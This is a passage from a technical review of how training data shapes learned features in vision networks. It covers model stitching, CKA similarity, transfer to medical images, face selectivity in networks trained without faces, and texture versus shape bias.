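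One alternative is to train the stitching layer to reproduce the second network's activations at the joint. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this is too strict, because it also penalises differences that don't affect the later layers. It proposes matching the activations in all the layers from the joint almost to the output. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) mentions another safeguard, which is to stitch from an untrained network as well, to see how much the stitching layer learns on its own. These objections weaken the claim that the early layers of ImageNet and Places networks are equivalent. The evidence that the later layers differ is less affected, because a method that is too lenient would make the networks look more similar than they are.

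### Comparing activations without joining networks

Similarity measures dispense with the second task altogether. Researchers run the same images through two networks and compare the activations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the most widely known of these measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for a layer of the other network. After subtracting each column's average, the usual version is

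CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high if pairs of images that produce similar activations in one layer also do so in the other.

Suppose each layer has one unit and the images show a beagle on a sofa, a spaniel in a field and an empty sofa. A unit that separates dogs from other things might have the centred activations 1, 1 and −2. One that separates indoors from outdoors might have 1, −2 and 1. Then CKA = (1 − 2 − 2)² / (6 · 6) = 0.25. If both units separated the dogs from the empty sofa, CKA would be 1.

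Rotating a layer's activations does not change its CKA with another layer, so the result, unlike a detector count, does not depend on whether features line up with single units. To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and looked for each layer's closest match in the other networks. The closest match by CKA was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the best of the older measures they tried.

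They then compared these networks with others trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Only the early layers were similar, whichever of the two datasets the test images came from. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the early layers are similar because of training and not just because of the shared design. The comparison with untrained networks was needed because they can resemble one another far more than chance would predict, as *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found with a different similarity score.

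CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. A detector for a rare object varies little over a typical set of images, so two layers can have a high CKA even if only one of them has that detector. CKA also depends on the choice of images. According to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), the models that are most alike on one image collection are not always most alike on another. Similarity rankings are more consistent across collections for models trained on images alone than for classifiers or models trained with captions.

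*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* shows mathematically that the alignment between two representations bounds the error that results from stitching them together. But neither measuring alignment nor stitching identifies which features cause a mismatch.

### Comparing the weights themselves

Two layers could produce similar activations with different weights, so Guth and Ménard (2024) compared the weights directly in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*. They began with the spatial part of the weights, the small patterns that each kernel applies to a channel. In a network with eight convolutional layers, a few basic patterns accounted for most of the kernels. From the second layer on, these patterns were much the same in every layer and in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They even emerged, slightly distorted, when the ImageNet labels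 were random.

If the patterns are so general, a network should not need to learn them. Guth and Ménard froze them and trained only the weights that combine channels, which preserved most of the accuracy. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports that a reduced version of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was almost as accurate on ImageNet with eight fixed spatial filters as with learned ones. The difference between a dog detector and a lamp detector must then lie mostly in how the network combines channels.

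These combinations are harder to compare because the units in each network come in a different order or mixture. Guth and Ménard found the rotation that best maps one network's activations onto the other's, and applied it to the weights of the next layer. They then measured how similar the main patterns in the weights were. On their scale, 0 is the similarity to a random rotation and 1 is the similarity expected between two samples of units with the same underlying pattern.

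Networks trained on two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes had similar weights over a range of layers, and so did networks trained on different CIFAR collections. The similarity faded gradually with depth. Datasets that were more varied or had more classes produced more relevant patterns. All the images were 32 pixels wide, so it is uncertain how far the results extend to full-size photographs.

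The experiment with random labels separates the effect of the labels from that of the images, which few others do. Two networks trained on the same images with different random labels had similar weights up to the fifth layer. The similarity between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones was only about 0.2. So the way channels combine depends on the labels even when the images stay the same. However, random labels force a network to memorise individual images, which is a far bigger change than giving all dog breeds one label.

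### From photographs to medical images

ImageNet, Places and CIFAR all consist of everyday photographs, so medical images are a harder test of whether early features are general. Disease may appear as a few small red dots in a photograph of the retina or as a local white patch in a chest X-ray. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 250,000 retinal photographs and 223,000 X-rays, starting either from random weights or from weights learned on ImageNet. They updated all the layers during training, as in Yosinski's AnB⁺.

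Starting from ImageNet weights made little difference. It raised a ResNet-50's AUC on retinal photographs from 96.4% to 96.7%. (AUC is the probability that the network scores a random image with the disease higher than a random one without it.) With only 5,000 training images, the gain was larger, from 92.2% to 94.6%, but smaller networks still gained almost nothing.

Part of the benefit of starting from ImageNet weights comes from their scale rather than from the learned features. Raghu and colleagues drew new random weights for each layer with the same average and spread as that layer's ImageNet weights, which keeps the scale but removes what was learned. With 10,000 retinal photographs, ResNet-50 reached 93.3% from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from the rescaled ones and 94.8% from the ImageNet weights, so scale accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement.

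To locate the rest, they copied only the first few layers from a network trained on ImageNet and counted the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 91%. The first layer alone gave the largest reduction in steps. Comparing activations before and after training suggested that the network reused features mainly in its two earliest stages. An artificial first layer of oriented edge filters worked as well as the ImageNet one, so the useful part of that layer appears to be its edge detectors.

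Yet one of the small networks trained on retinal photographs did not appear to learn any edge detectors when it started from random weights. When it started from ImageNet weights, it lost some of the edge detectors it had inherited. Theory predicts something like this for images with few ordinary edges. In ResNet-50, the first-layer filters hardly changed during training, even when they started out random, so a large network keeping its ImageNet filters is weak evidence that it needs them.

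### Whether vision transformers follow the same pattern

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, but researchers still apply them to vision transformers. *IRIS* (2026), for example, cites Yosinski and colleagues for the claim that representations become steadily more task-specific with depth. Experiments on transformers show a less regular pattern.

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, extended Raghu's comparison to five medical datasets and to transformers. On 3,662 retinal photographs, they scored how well each network's disease grades matched the correct ones, with 1 as perfect agreement. A small transformer scored 0.68 from random weights, 0.72 from rescaled random weights and 0.89 from ImageNet weights. ResNet-50 scored 0.85, 0.85 and 0.89 from the same three starting points. The transformer depended far more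 on learned features than ResNet-50 did, and rescaling its random weights helped it only a little.

Matsoukas and colleagues then copied ImageNet weights up to a certain depth and used rescaled random weights above it. The transformer's accuracy rose steeply with the first few copied layers and then levelled off. On small datasets, the convolutional networks gained a little from every layer. In another test, the first five of the transformer's twelve layers did about as well as all twelve. They suggest that a transformer's early layers need a lot of data to learn to attend to nearby patches, whereas convolutional networks are local by design.

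The early layers of a transformer are thus the most reusable, as in convolutional networks, but they may hold more than edge features. Matsoukas and colleagues found that features useful for the final diagnosis already emerged in these layers. With more medical images, networks also switched from reusing ImageNet features to adapting them at earlier layers, so the layer at which dependence on the data begins is not a fixed property of a network.

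Stitching appears at first to reverse the usual pattern. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined DINOv2 to SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text from the web. Both models have 24 layers. When the researchers trained the stitching layer on labels alone, joining the models at layer 2 gave 25.1% accuracy on satellite photographs, and joining them at later layers gave much higher accuracy. First training the stitching layer to reproduce the second model's final features improved the results, but joining at early layers still worked less well than joining at later ones. They suggest that early layers may hold features specific to each model's training, while later layers hold features that transfer more easily.

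Their own control casts doubt on this explanation. They also inserted the stitching layer between the early and later layers of a single model, and measured accuracy on the same satellite photographs:

| Early layers → later layers | Joined at layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 41.5% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 | 50.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
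| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 53.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% |

Accuracy rises with depth even when both parts come from the same model, so differences in training data cannot be the reason. A more likely cause is that a stitching layer is hard to train when many frozen layers separate it from the output, a difficulty Mai and colleagues describe. The mixed models also do better than the single ones at every depth shown, so these results give no sign that their features are incompatible. But the test requires recognising what a satellite photograph shows, and two models could both do that well with different detectors.

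*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a 12-layer transformer for finding gravitational lenses, galaxies whose mass bends the light of objects behind them. The researchers trained it on simulated images and then on real ones from the Euclid telescope, and used CKA to measure how much each layer changed. The last three layers changed most and layers 3 to 9 stayed fairly stable, but the first two also shifted substantially, which is another departure from the usual pattern. Both sets showed the same subject, so differences in fine detail between simulated and real images may have caused the early shift.

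## Removing a kind of object from the training set

If a network detects dogs because its training images show dogs, a network trained without images of dogs should lack a dog detector. Researchers can test this directly by removing every image of one kind of object from the training set, training a new network on the rest and looking for the detector. Comparing detector counts for ImageNet and Places or transplanting layers can't test it directly.

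Faces are the best-studied case, because neuroscientists want to know whether the brain regions that respond to faces depend on a person having seen faces. ImageNet suits the question well because none of its classes is "face", but people appear in many of its photographs of other things.

### Training without faces

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues ran an early test on a network that learned without labels. Like Olshausen and Field's procedure, the network learned to reconstruct its input with few active units, but it had three stacked stages. They trained it on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, then measured how well each unit separated 13,026 faces from about 24,000 other pictures. The best unit classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "not a face".

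They used a face-detection program to remove the frames with faces and trained the network again. The best unit then reached 72.5%, slightly below the 74% reached by the best of 100,000 simple filters applied directly to the pixels.

In the main study of this kind, *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues removed images with faces from the training set of a classifier. They searched ImageNet with a face-detection program and then had two people check the images. They discarded any image that either person judged to contain the face of a human or other primate, or a face-like drawing or object. They also dropped every class left with fewer than 640 images, so some of the removed images had no faces. These two steps reduced the training set from 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes to 662,619 images in 736 classes.

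Xu and colleagues trained an AlexNet on the remaining images and compared it with a standard AlexNet trained on all of ImageNet. They counted a unit in the last convolutional layer as face-selective if its average activation was highest for faces among 205 categories of test images, and significantly higher than for the next category.

| Test | Trained without faces | Trained on all of ImageNet |
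|---|---|---|
| Face-selective units (out of 256) | 2 | 4 |
| Activation for faces ÷ activation for the second category | 1.29 | 3.63 |
| Breadth of response | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Faces recognised among 205 categories | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 69.3% | 65.9% |

The breadth of a unit's response is

S = (average of rᵢ)² / (average of rᵢ²),

where rᵢ is its average activation for category i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A unit that responds equally to everything has a breadth of 1, and one that responds to a single category out of n has a breadth of 1/n. The face units of the network trained without faces therefore responded to many other things almost as strongly.

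For the last two tests in the table, Xu and colleagues trained new upper layers on photographs of faces. Like transplants, these tests show what information the layers contain, not what single units detect. The network trained without faces was slightly better at telling people apart, with an effect size of 0.20 (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation), so this task evidently does not require a face detector. Xu and colleagues suggest that features learned from other objects are rich enough to describe a face.

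The two networks differed more when the faces were turned upside down. In the standard AlexNet, the two most selective units responded much more strongly to upright faces than to inverted ones, with an effect size of 1.44. In the network trained without faces, the responses to upright and inverted faces did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). Xu and colleagues conclude that experience of faces makes units sensitive to how the parts are arranged, though they used only 20 faces for this test.

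Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two face-selective units, so these units are not an accident of one training run. The comparison with the standard AlexNet is less secure, because that network saw almost twice as many images and had 264 more classes to distinguish, and either difference could make its units more selective. A better control would be a network trained after removing the same number of images that don't contain faces. The training set without human faces also still included dogs, cats and other animals, whose faces have two eyes above a nose too.

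In both studies, networks trained without faces kept only a weak preference for them, though Le and colleagues concluded that the face detector had disappeared and Xu and colleagues concluded that it had survived. In the YouTube network, the best unit's lead over always giving the same answer fell from 16.9 points to 7.7.

### Preferences for faces before any training

The weak preference might not come from training at all. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested an untrained AlexNet with random weights on 200 greyscale images from each of six categories: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. The categories were similar in brightness, contrast, and the size and position of the object. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 units responded significantly more to faces than to any other category.

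Baek and colleagues found 250 face-selective units out of 43,264, or about 0.6%. The total is large because they count each of the 169 positions in a channel as a separate unit. They required p < 0.001 and did not correct for the number of units tested, but at most about 43 units would pass by chance, so chance does not explain the result. The units also responded more strongly to four new sets of faces than to pictures of other things. They responded no more strongly to scrambled faces than to other objects, which suggests that they were not just responding to eyes or skin texture.

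To measure how strongly a unit prefers faces, Baek and colleagues used an index:

FSI = (R_face − R_other) / √((σ²_face + σ²_other)/2)

Here R is the unit's average activation for faces or for all other images, and σ is the standard deviation. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to faces and other images. The study then trained networks on three versions of ImageNet and compared their face-selective units with those in untrained networks.

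| Training set | Classes | Face-selective units measured | Selectivity compared with no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4,267 | – |
| ImageNet classes without recognisable faces | 500 | 2,452 | Lower |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 1,000 | 3,561 | Lower |
| ImageNet with a class of faces added | 1,001 | 3,585 | Higher |

Training reduced the number of face-selective units in every case, but only training on the set with a class of faces made the remaining units more selective. Baek and colleagues propose that training on faces makes units that already strongly prefer faces more selective and eliminates those with a weaker preference.

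Ordinary ImageNet also contains faces, yet training on it lowered selectivity. This suggests that the label may matter as much as the images. The theory of feature importance would predict this, because faces in the background do little to identify a class. But the added class introduced new images and a new label together. Adding the same photographs under existing labels would show whether the images or the label made the difference. The set without faces also had only half the classes, so its effect cannot be attributed to the absence of faces alone.

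Both groups compare their networks with monkeys. In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) describe wearing masks to raise macaques for a year without letting them see a face. Brain scans found no face-selective regions in these animals, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed normally. But *Face processing in animal models* reports that Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred to look at them. Animals may be born with some mechanism for faces, so Xu and colleagues used AlexNet, which has no such mechanism built in.

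### How strict the test of selectivity is

*Category selectivity observed in the human brain* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) contradicts the claim about untrained networks. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 36 trained models and 20 untrained ones (four designs, each with five sets of random weights). They found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in the trained models, but none of the untrained models met their criterion.

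In this study, a unit counts as face-selective if its response to faces exceeds its response to every other category with a t-statistic above 7 (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹²), and if the preference holds on a separate set of images. Lowering the threshold to 3 (p ≈ 0.003) revealed some selective units in untrained models, but their preferences did not hold consistently on the second set.

An invented unit shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose its average activation for faces is 0.4 standard deviations higher than for any other category, and researchers test it with 200 images of each. Then

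t = 0.4 × √(200/2) = 4.

This is significant at p < 0.001, so the unit would probably count as face-selective under the similar, rank-based test that Baek and colleagues used. It would fail Dipani and Ratan Murty's criterion, which for this number of images is a difference of at least 0.7 standard deviations. Neither criterion guarantees that a unit detects faces well. If the activations follow bell curves, a unit with a difference of 0.4 standard deviations responds more strongly to a random face than to a random other image 61% of the time, and a unit with a difference of 0.7 does so 69% of the time.

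Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, used a more lenient threshold, and their results fall between the other two. They looked for units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words in one of the upper layers of AlexNet. These units made up 14.6% of the layer with random weights and 35.7% after training on ImageNet without labels. Their average t-statistic was 6.6 before training and 13.4 after. In the untrained network, the units' preferences did not extend to a second set of images, which were in colour and showed a wider range of objects.

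The preferences carried over to new images for Baek and colleagues but not in the two later studies, and the reason is not obvious. The choice of images may explain the difference, since Baek and colleagues describe new images only for the faces, while the later studies replaced the other categories as well. A unit with random weights might separate faces from one set of hands, horns and chairs because of a difference in shape or shading that does not hold for another set of objects. If so, untrained networks contain units that prefer faces in a given test, but not reliably enough to count as face detectors.

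### Removing animals as well

Since Xu and colleagues left animals in the training set, the surviving preference could have come from dogs and cats. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, using Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. They removed the pictures of people and trained five networks on the rest. They then removed the animals too, another 48 categories, and trained the same five designs again. Finally, they retrained only the last layer of each network to separate faces from objects.

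One test used pictures of objects that happen to look like faces. The networks trained with animals classified these as faces 6 to 13 percentage points more often than they did ordinary objects. Without animals, the difference was 2 to 11 points, and it was no longer significant in two of the five networks. Whether or not the training set included animals, most networks were also less likely to recognise a face when it was upside down. Including animals increased this effect by an average of only 1.5 points.

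Zhao and colleagues conclude that the ability to process faces can emerge from training on objects. But the last layer was trained on 12,880 photographs of faces, so it could have become tuned to upright faces at that stage. The experiment shows that a further layer can build a face detector from the features in the earlier layers, but not that those layers already contained one. The detectors were also not very good, since the networks trained without animals misclassified ordinary objects as faces 24% to 41% of the time.

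(Another of their experiments used ready-made ImageNet networks, on the assumption that these had never seen a human face because ImageNet's faces are blurred. Xu and colleagues used a ready-made network from the same software library as their example of one that had seen faces. The experiment with Caltech-256 does not depend on this assumption.)

Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, removed people and animals from the training set of networks that predict brain activity instead of labels. They trained the networks from random weights on scans of four people looking at photographs. One network learned to predict activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, and had one output unit for each voxel, a small volume of the brain. They labelled these units by network dissection, using "head" as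 the nearest available concept to "face".

With the full training set, 2,192 units matched "head", and the typical overlap score was about 0.13. After the researchers removed every photograph with a person in it, 1,935 units still matched, with a typical score of about 0.08, which equals the median for head detectors in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The preference for heads also persisted when they removed all the animals.

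No other preference in these experiments survived as strongly, but the training objective helps to explain why this one did. The network was trained to match the responses of brains that had seen faces all their lives. If the face area responds slightly to round things, such as clocks or plates, a network can learn that response from photographs without people and then extend it to faces. Khosla and Wehbe found evidence for something like this when they optimised images to activate two of the units in the network trained without people and got concentric circles.

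### Networks trained only on faces

The opposite experiment is to train a network only on faces. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (Rajesh, Jacob and Arun, 2024) compares two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, each trained separately on ImageNet, Places365 and photographs of faces. It tests all nine resulting networks for 14 properties of human or monkey vision.

One of these was the Thatcher effect. If someone turns the eyes and mouth in a photograph upside down, the face looks grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole photograph is upside down. A network shows the effect if the change alters its activations more for an upright face than for an inverted one. Among these nine networks, the effect appeared only after training on faces. The incidental faces in ImageNet were not enough to produce it.

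Networks trained only on faces also had drawbacks. None had units whose selectivity for shape went together with selectivity for texture, a property found in the brain. The convolutional ones also lost a humanlike response to partly hidden objects, but so did those trained on scenes. A faces-only model also has low universality, meaning few of its features recur in other models.

The Thatcher effect is better evidence that a network has learned from faces than a preference for faces is, because the effect depends on how the parts of a face fit together. But the face networks were also trained on a different task, telling people apart. The orientation of a mouth is little help in separating faces from chairs. Training one network to identify people and another to separate the same photographs from objects would show whether face images are enough to produce the effect without the identification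 task. Rajesh and colleagues measured whole layers, so their result does not show whether individual units detect faces.

### Why a unit that prefers faces may owe nothing to faces

Every unit responds more to some categories than to others, so a few units are bound to prefer faces. If preferences were spread evenly over the 205 categories, an average of 1.25 of the 256 units that Xu and colleagues examined would prefer each category. The networks trained without faces each had one or two face-selective units. Those units passed a significance test, but their number alone does not suggest anything special about faces. The ratio of 3.63 in the standard AlexNet is harder to explain without faces in the training set.

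Faces also share features with other objects. Arcaro and Livingstone suggest that, in the parts of the monkey brain that become face regions, neurons first respond to round or concentric shapes, which clocks have as well as faces, and become more specific with experience. The concentric circles in Khosla and Wehbe's network would fit this account. Faces may also be easy to separate from other objects. In untrained networks, Baek and colleagues found selective units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including gazanias, which are daisy-like flowers. A class tended to have more of these units if its images produced activations similar to one another and different from those of other classes (a correlation of 0.59).

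This agrees with the theoretical prediction that shared features remain when a category is removed from the training set. A detector for round shapes with darker spots inside would be useful for many photographs. It would also respond more strongly to faces than to most objects, so it could look like a face detector in a study that tested it only on faces and objects.

Dipani and Ratan Murty point out that "selective" can describe both a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to everything but slightly more to faces. Researchers therefore need to compare the whole pattern of responses, including those to other round objects and to rearranged faces. Even sensitivity to orientation does not prove that a unit's selectivity came from training on faces. Xu and colleagues found this sensitivity only in the network trained with faces, but Baek and colleagues report that units in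 their untrained networks also responded less to upside-down faces.

Most of these experiments searched for single units that detect faces, so they could also have missed a face detector spread across many units in a layer.

### Tracing a concept to particular training images

Removing a whole category does not show which of its images mattered. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tried to find which images mattered for two concepts. These were snakes, which make up 17 ImageNet classes, and transitions from fine detail to a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background. They trained networks on a tenth of ImageNet, or roughly 128,000 images.

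Konz and colleagues located each concept with a linear probe, a small classifier trained to find a direction in a layer's activations that separates examples of the concept from other images. They then used TRAK, a method that estimates how much each training image contributed to the probe's outputs, and averaged the estimates over many test images. For snakes, the most influential images had typical snake textures at an early layer and showed whole snakes at deeper layers. With the probe restricted to a few units, almost all the images with extreme scores, high or low, had a honeycomb texture resembling scales.

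To check whether the most influential images were necessary, Konz and colleagues removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. The new probes were as accurate as the original ones, even with 10,000 images removed. The researchers conclude that a concept depends on many images rather than a few special examples. Most images that show the concept had similar influence scores, which supports this conclusion.

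However, the probes were trained on pictures of snakes, which Konz and colleagues did not change when they removed images from the networks' training set. A network that had never seen a snake might still have features for scales and curved bodies, and the probe could combine these into a snake direction. The training set contained only about 2,200 snakes, so removing 10,000 images could have removed all of them, but Konz and colleagues do not report how many snakes they removed. The test set for the other concept had only 20 images in total, with and without the concept, which is too few to reveal a small change.

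None of these experiments removes wheels or dogs and then looks for wheel or ear detectors. The closest are the networks trained without animals, but Zhao and colleagues tested those networks for faces. A test for floppy ears would need a network trained without dogs, a control network trained with the same number of images of other things removed, and test images in which only the ears differ. Wheels would be harder to test because removing every image with a wheel would also remove most of the cars, bicycles and streets.

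## Changing which visual cues the training set rewards

Researchers can change how well an object's outline, surface or colour predicts its label without removing objects such as dogs or faces from the training set. For example, a beagle's ears and coat are both cues to its breed. If networks form ear detectors because ears help them identify breeds, making the coat a more or less useful cue should affect those detectors, even though the pictures show the same dogs.

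### Repainting ImageNet

The best-known experiment of this kind sets texture against shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, began by testing ordinary ImageNet networks on images whose cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images in 16 categories, using only objects and textures that all four networks in the test could recognise separately. "Cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. The shape bias of a network is

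n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of shape answers and n_t the number of texture answers. All other answers are ignored.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for InceptionV1, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. InceptionV1 therefore gave texture answers more than two-thirds of the time, although it contains circuits that depend on which side of a dog's head the neck is on.

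Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This left most outlines intact but made surface texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

To check that the repainting had removed the useful textures, they tested networks whose receptive fields are at most 9 pixels wide. On ordinary ImageNet, such a network's top five guesses included the correct class 70.0% of the time. On the repainted version this fell to 10.0%, while a full ResNet-50 still reached 79.0%. Tiny patches of fur or skin are therefore much more useful for classifying ordinary ImageNet images than repainted ones.

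A network trained on the repainted dogs would probably depend less on fur detectors and more on detectors for the outlines of ears and muzzles. The experiment did not check this, because it recorded only the networks' answers. Its ResNet-50 also started from ImageNet weights, so training may have made it rely more on part detectors it already had.

### Cropping, blur and contrast

Less drastic changes to the training images also affect how much a model relies on shape rather than texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of images. A standard alteration is to cut out a random piece, sometimes as small as 8% of the picture, and enlarge it. Such a piece of a dog photograph may show plenty of fur but no complete ear. Always using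 the centre of the picture instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

They then returned to random crops and added other alterations one after another:

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
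| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Because the shape bias is a ratio, the separate columns for shape and texture answers are needed to show why it rose. Shape answers more than tripled in this case. A network could also have reached 62.2% without getting any better at recognising shapes, if its shape answers had stayed at 11.7% and its texture answers had fallen to 7.1%.

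Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the images during training to imitate how human vision matures. The images started out blurred and pale, with weaker contrasts removed, and gradually became normal. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, this raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. With the mildest settings, accuracy also rose, from 63.0% to 65.0%.

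Reduced contrast produced most of the effect. On its own it gave 73%, while blur alone gave 41%, compared with 85% for one intermediate version of the schedule. The network also gave fewer shape answers when the researchers shuffled the order of the same alterations over time. Two networks can therefore be trained on similarly altered versions of the same photographs and still come to rely on different cues.

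### Whether a shape answer requires a shape detector

A network may represent a cue that its answers do not reflect. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of ordinary ImageNet networks to identify the shape or texture in images where the two conflict. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, where chance is about 6%. In the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Accuracy for shape fell in later layers, so the final layers seem to discard some of the shape information extracted earlier. A network whose answers favor texture could therefore still have detectors for ears and muzzles in its earlier layers, although a probe may also read shape from many units that detect no part individually.

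Conversely, a network can have a high shape bias without recognising how parts are arranged. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. Training on repainted images greatly increased networks' shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Lu and colleagues found something similar with shapes hidden in scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images recognised 14.3% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36.2% for one trained with their strongest schedule.

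Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) doubt that ordinary networks favour texture at all. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they object that the conflicting images spread the texture over both the object and the background, and that the texture often carries colours and bits of outline with it. They instead suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. Smoothing away texture left a standard ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, left it with 83%. Shuffling a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, left it with only 28%, while people kept 76%.

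If this is right, the network depends most on shapes about the size of an ear or a muzzle, as one would expect of a network with part detectors. But the shuffling was a stronger intervention than the smoothing, which may explain part of the gap between 80% and 28%. By the researchers' measures, nearly the same smoothing filter left 52% of the texture in a set of test photographs, while shuffling on the 6×6 grid left 18% of the shape. The dependence on local shape also varied with the training procedure. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6×6 grid.

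Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagree about which texture a conflicting image contains. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes. They made separate images for the two cues and scored each answer as 1 divided by the rank of the correct label among all 1,000 classes. Dividing the average texture score by the sum of the average texture and shape scores gives a texture preference of 0.49 for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the older test. A result near one half partly reflects their choice of classes, since they picked ten that are easy to recognise by shape and ten that are easy to recognise by texture.

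### Where current models stand

Results for recent models depend on both the training and the test. Lu and colleagues found a shape bias of 20% to 40% in most networks, whatever their design or training set. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision models mostly follow texture when cues conflict, and that language guidance during training shifts them considerably towards shape. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, both favour shape on the images of Kim and colleagues, but only one of three OpenCLIP models clearly favours it on the older images with conflicting cues.

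DINOv2 and transformers trained with text, such as SigLIP2, score highest on the rearranged pictures. Doshi and colleagues compared two transformers of the same size with similar ImageNet accuracy. The one trained with text recognised both pictures in 77.8% of pairs, compared with 23.6% for the one trained on class labels. The two models differ in both training images and objective, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

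*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that texture bias is rooted in the design of convolutional networks, and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. Repainting did not improve recognition of rearranged parts, which supports this view. But the transformer trained on class labels scored low, so changing the architecture is not sufficient either. ResNet-50's shape bias also rose from 22% to 81% with no change in its design, so design alone cannot determine which cue a network's answers follow.

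Two further results suggest that recent models represent both shape and texture. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes probes that use a model's activations to separate objects from their background. In several transformers, the probes worked just as well when the researchers randomised the textures. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that, in models that answer questions about images, the wording of the question can shift the answers towards shape or texture with little effect on accuracy. If the same weights can produce both kinds of answer, a model's shape bias is a poor guide to which detectors it contains.

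### When two cues predict the same label

Nobody knows exactly how well each cue in a photograph predicts the label, so Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated their own images for *What shapes feature representations?*. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these images and measured how well linear probes could read each property from the later layers before and after training.

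Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified colour perfectly. They also identified shape and texture better than chance, with higher accuracy for shape. Training the network to name one of these properties while the other two were irrelevant made that property easier to read from the layer, unless it was already perfectly readable. The irrelevant properties became harder to read than in the untrained network, but remained partly readable.

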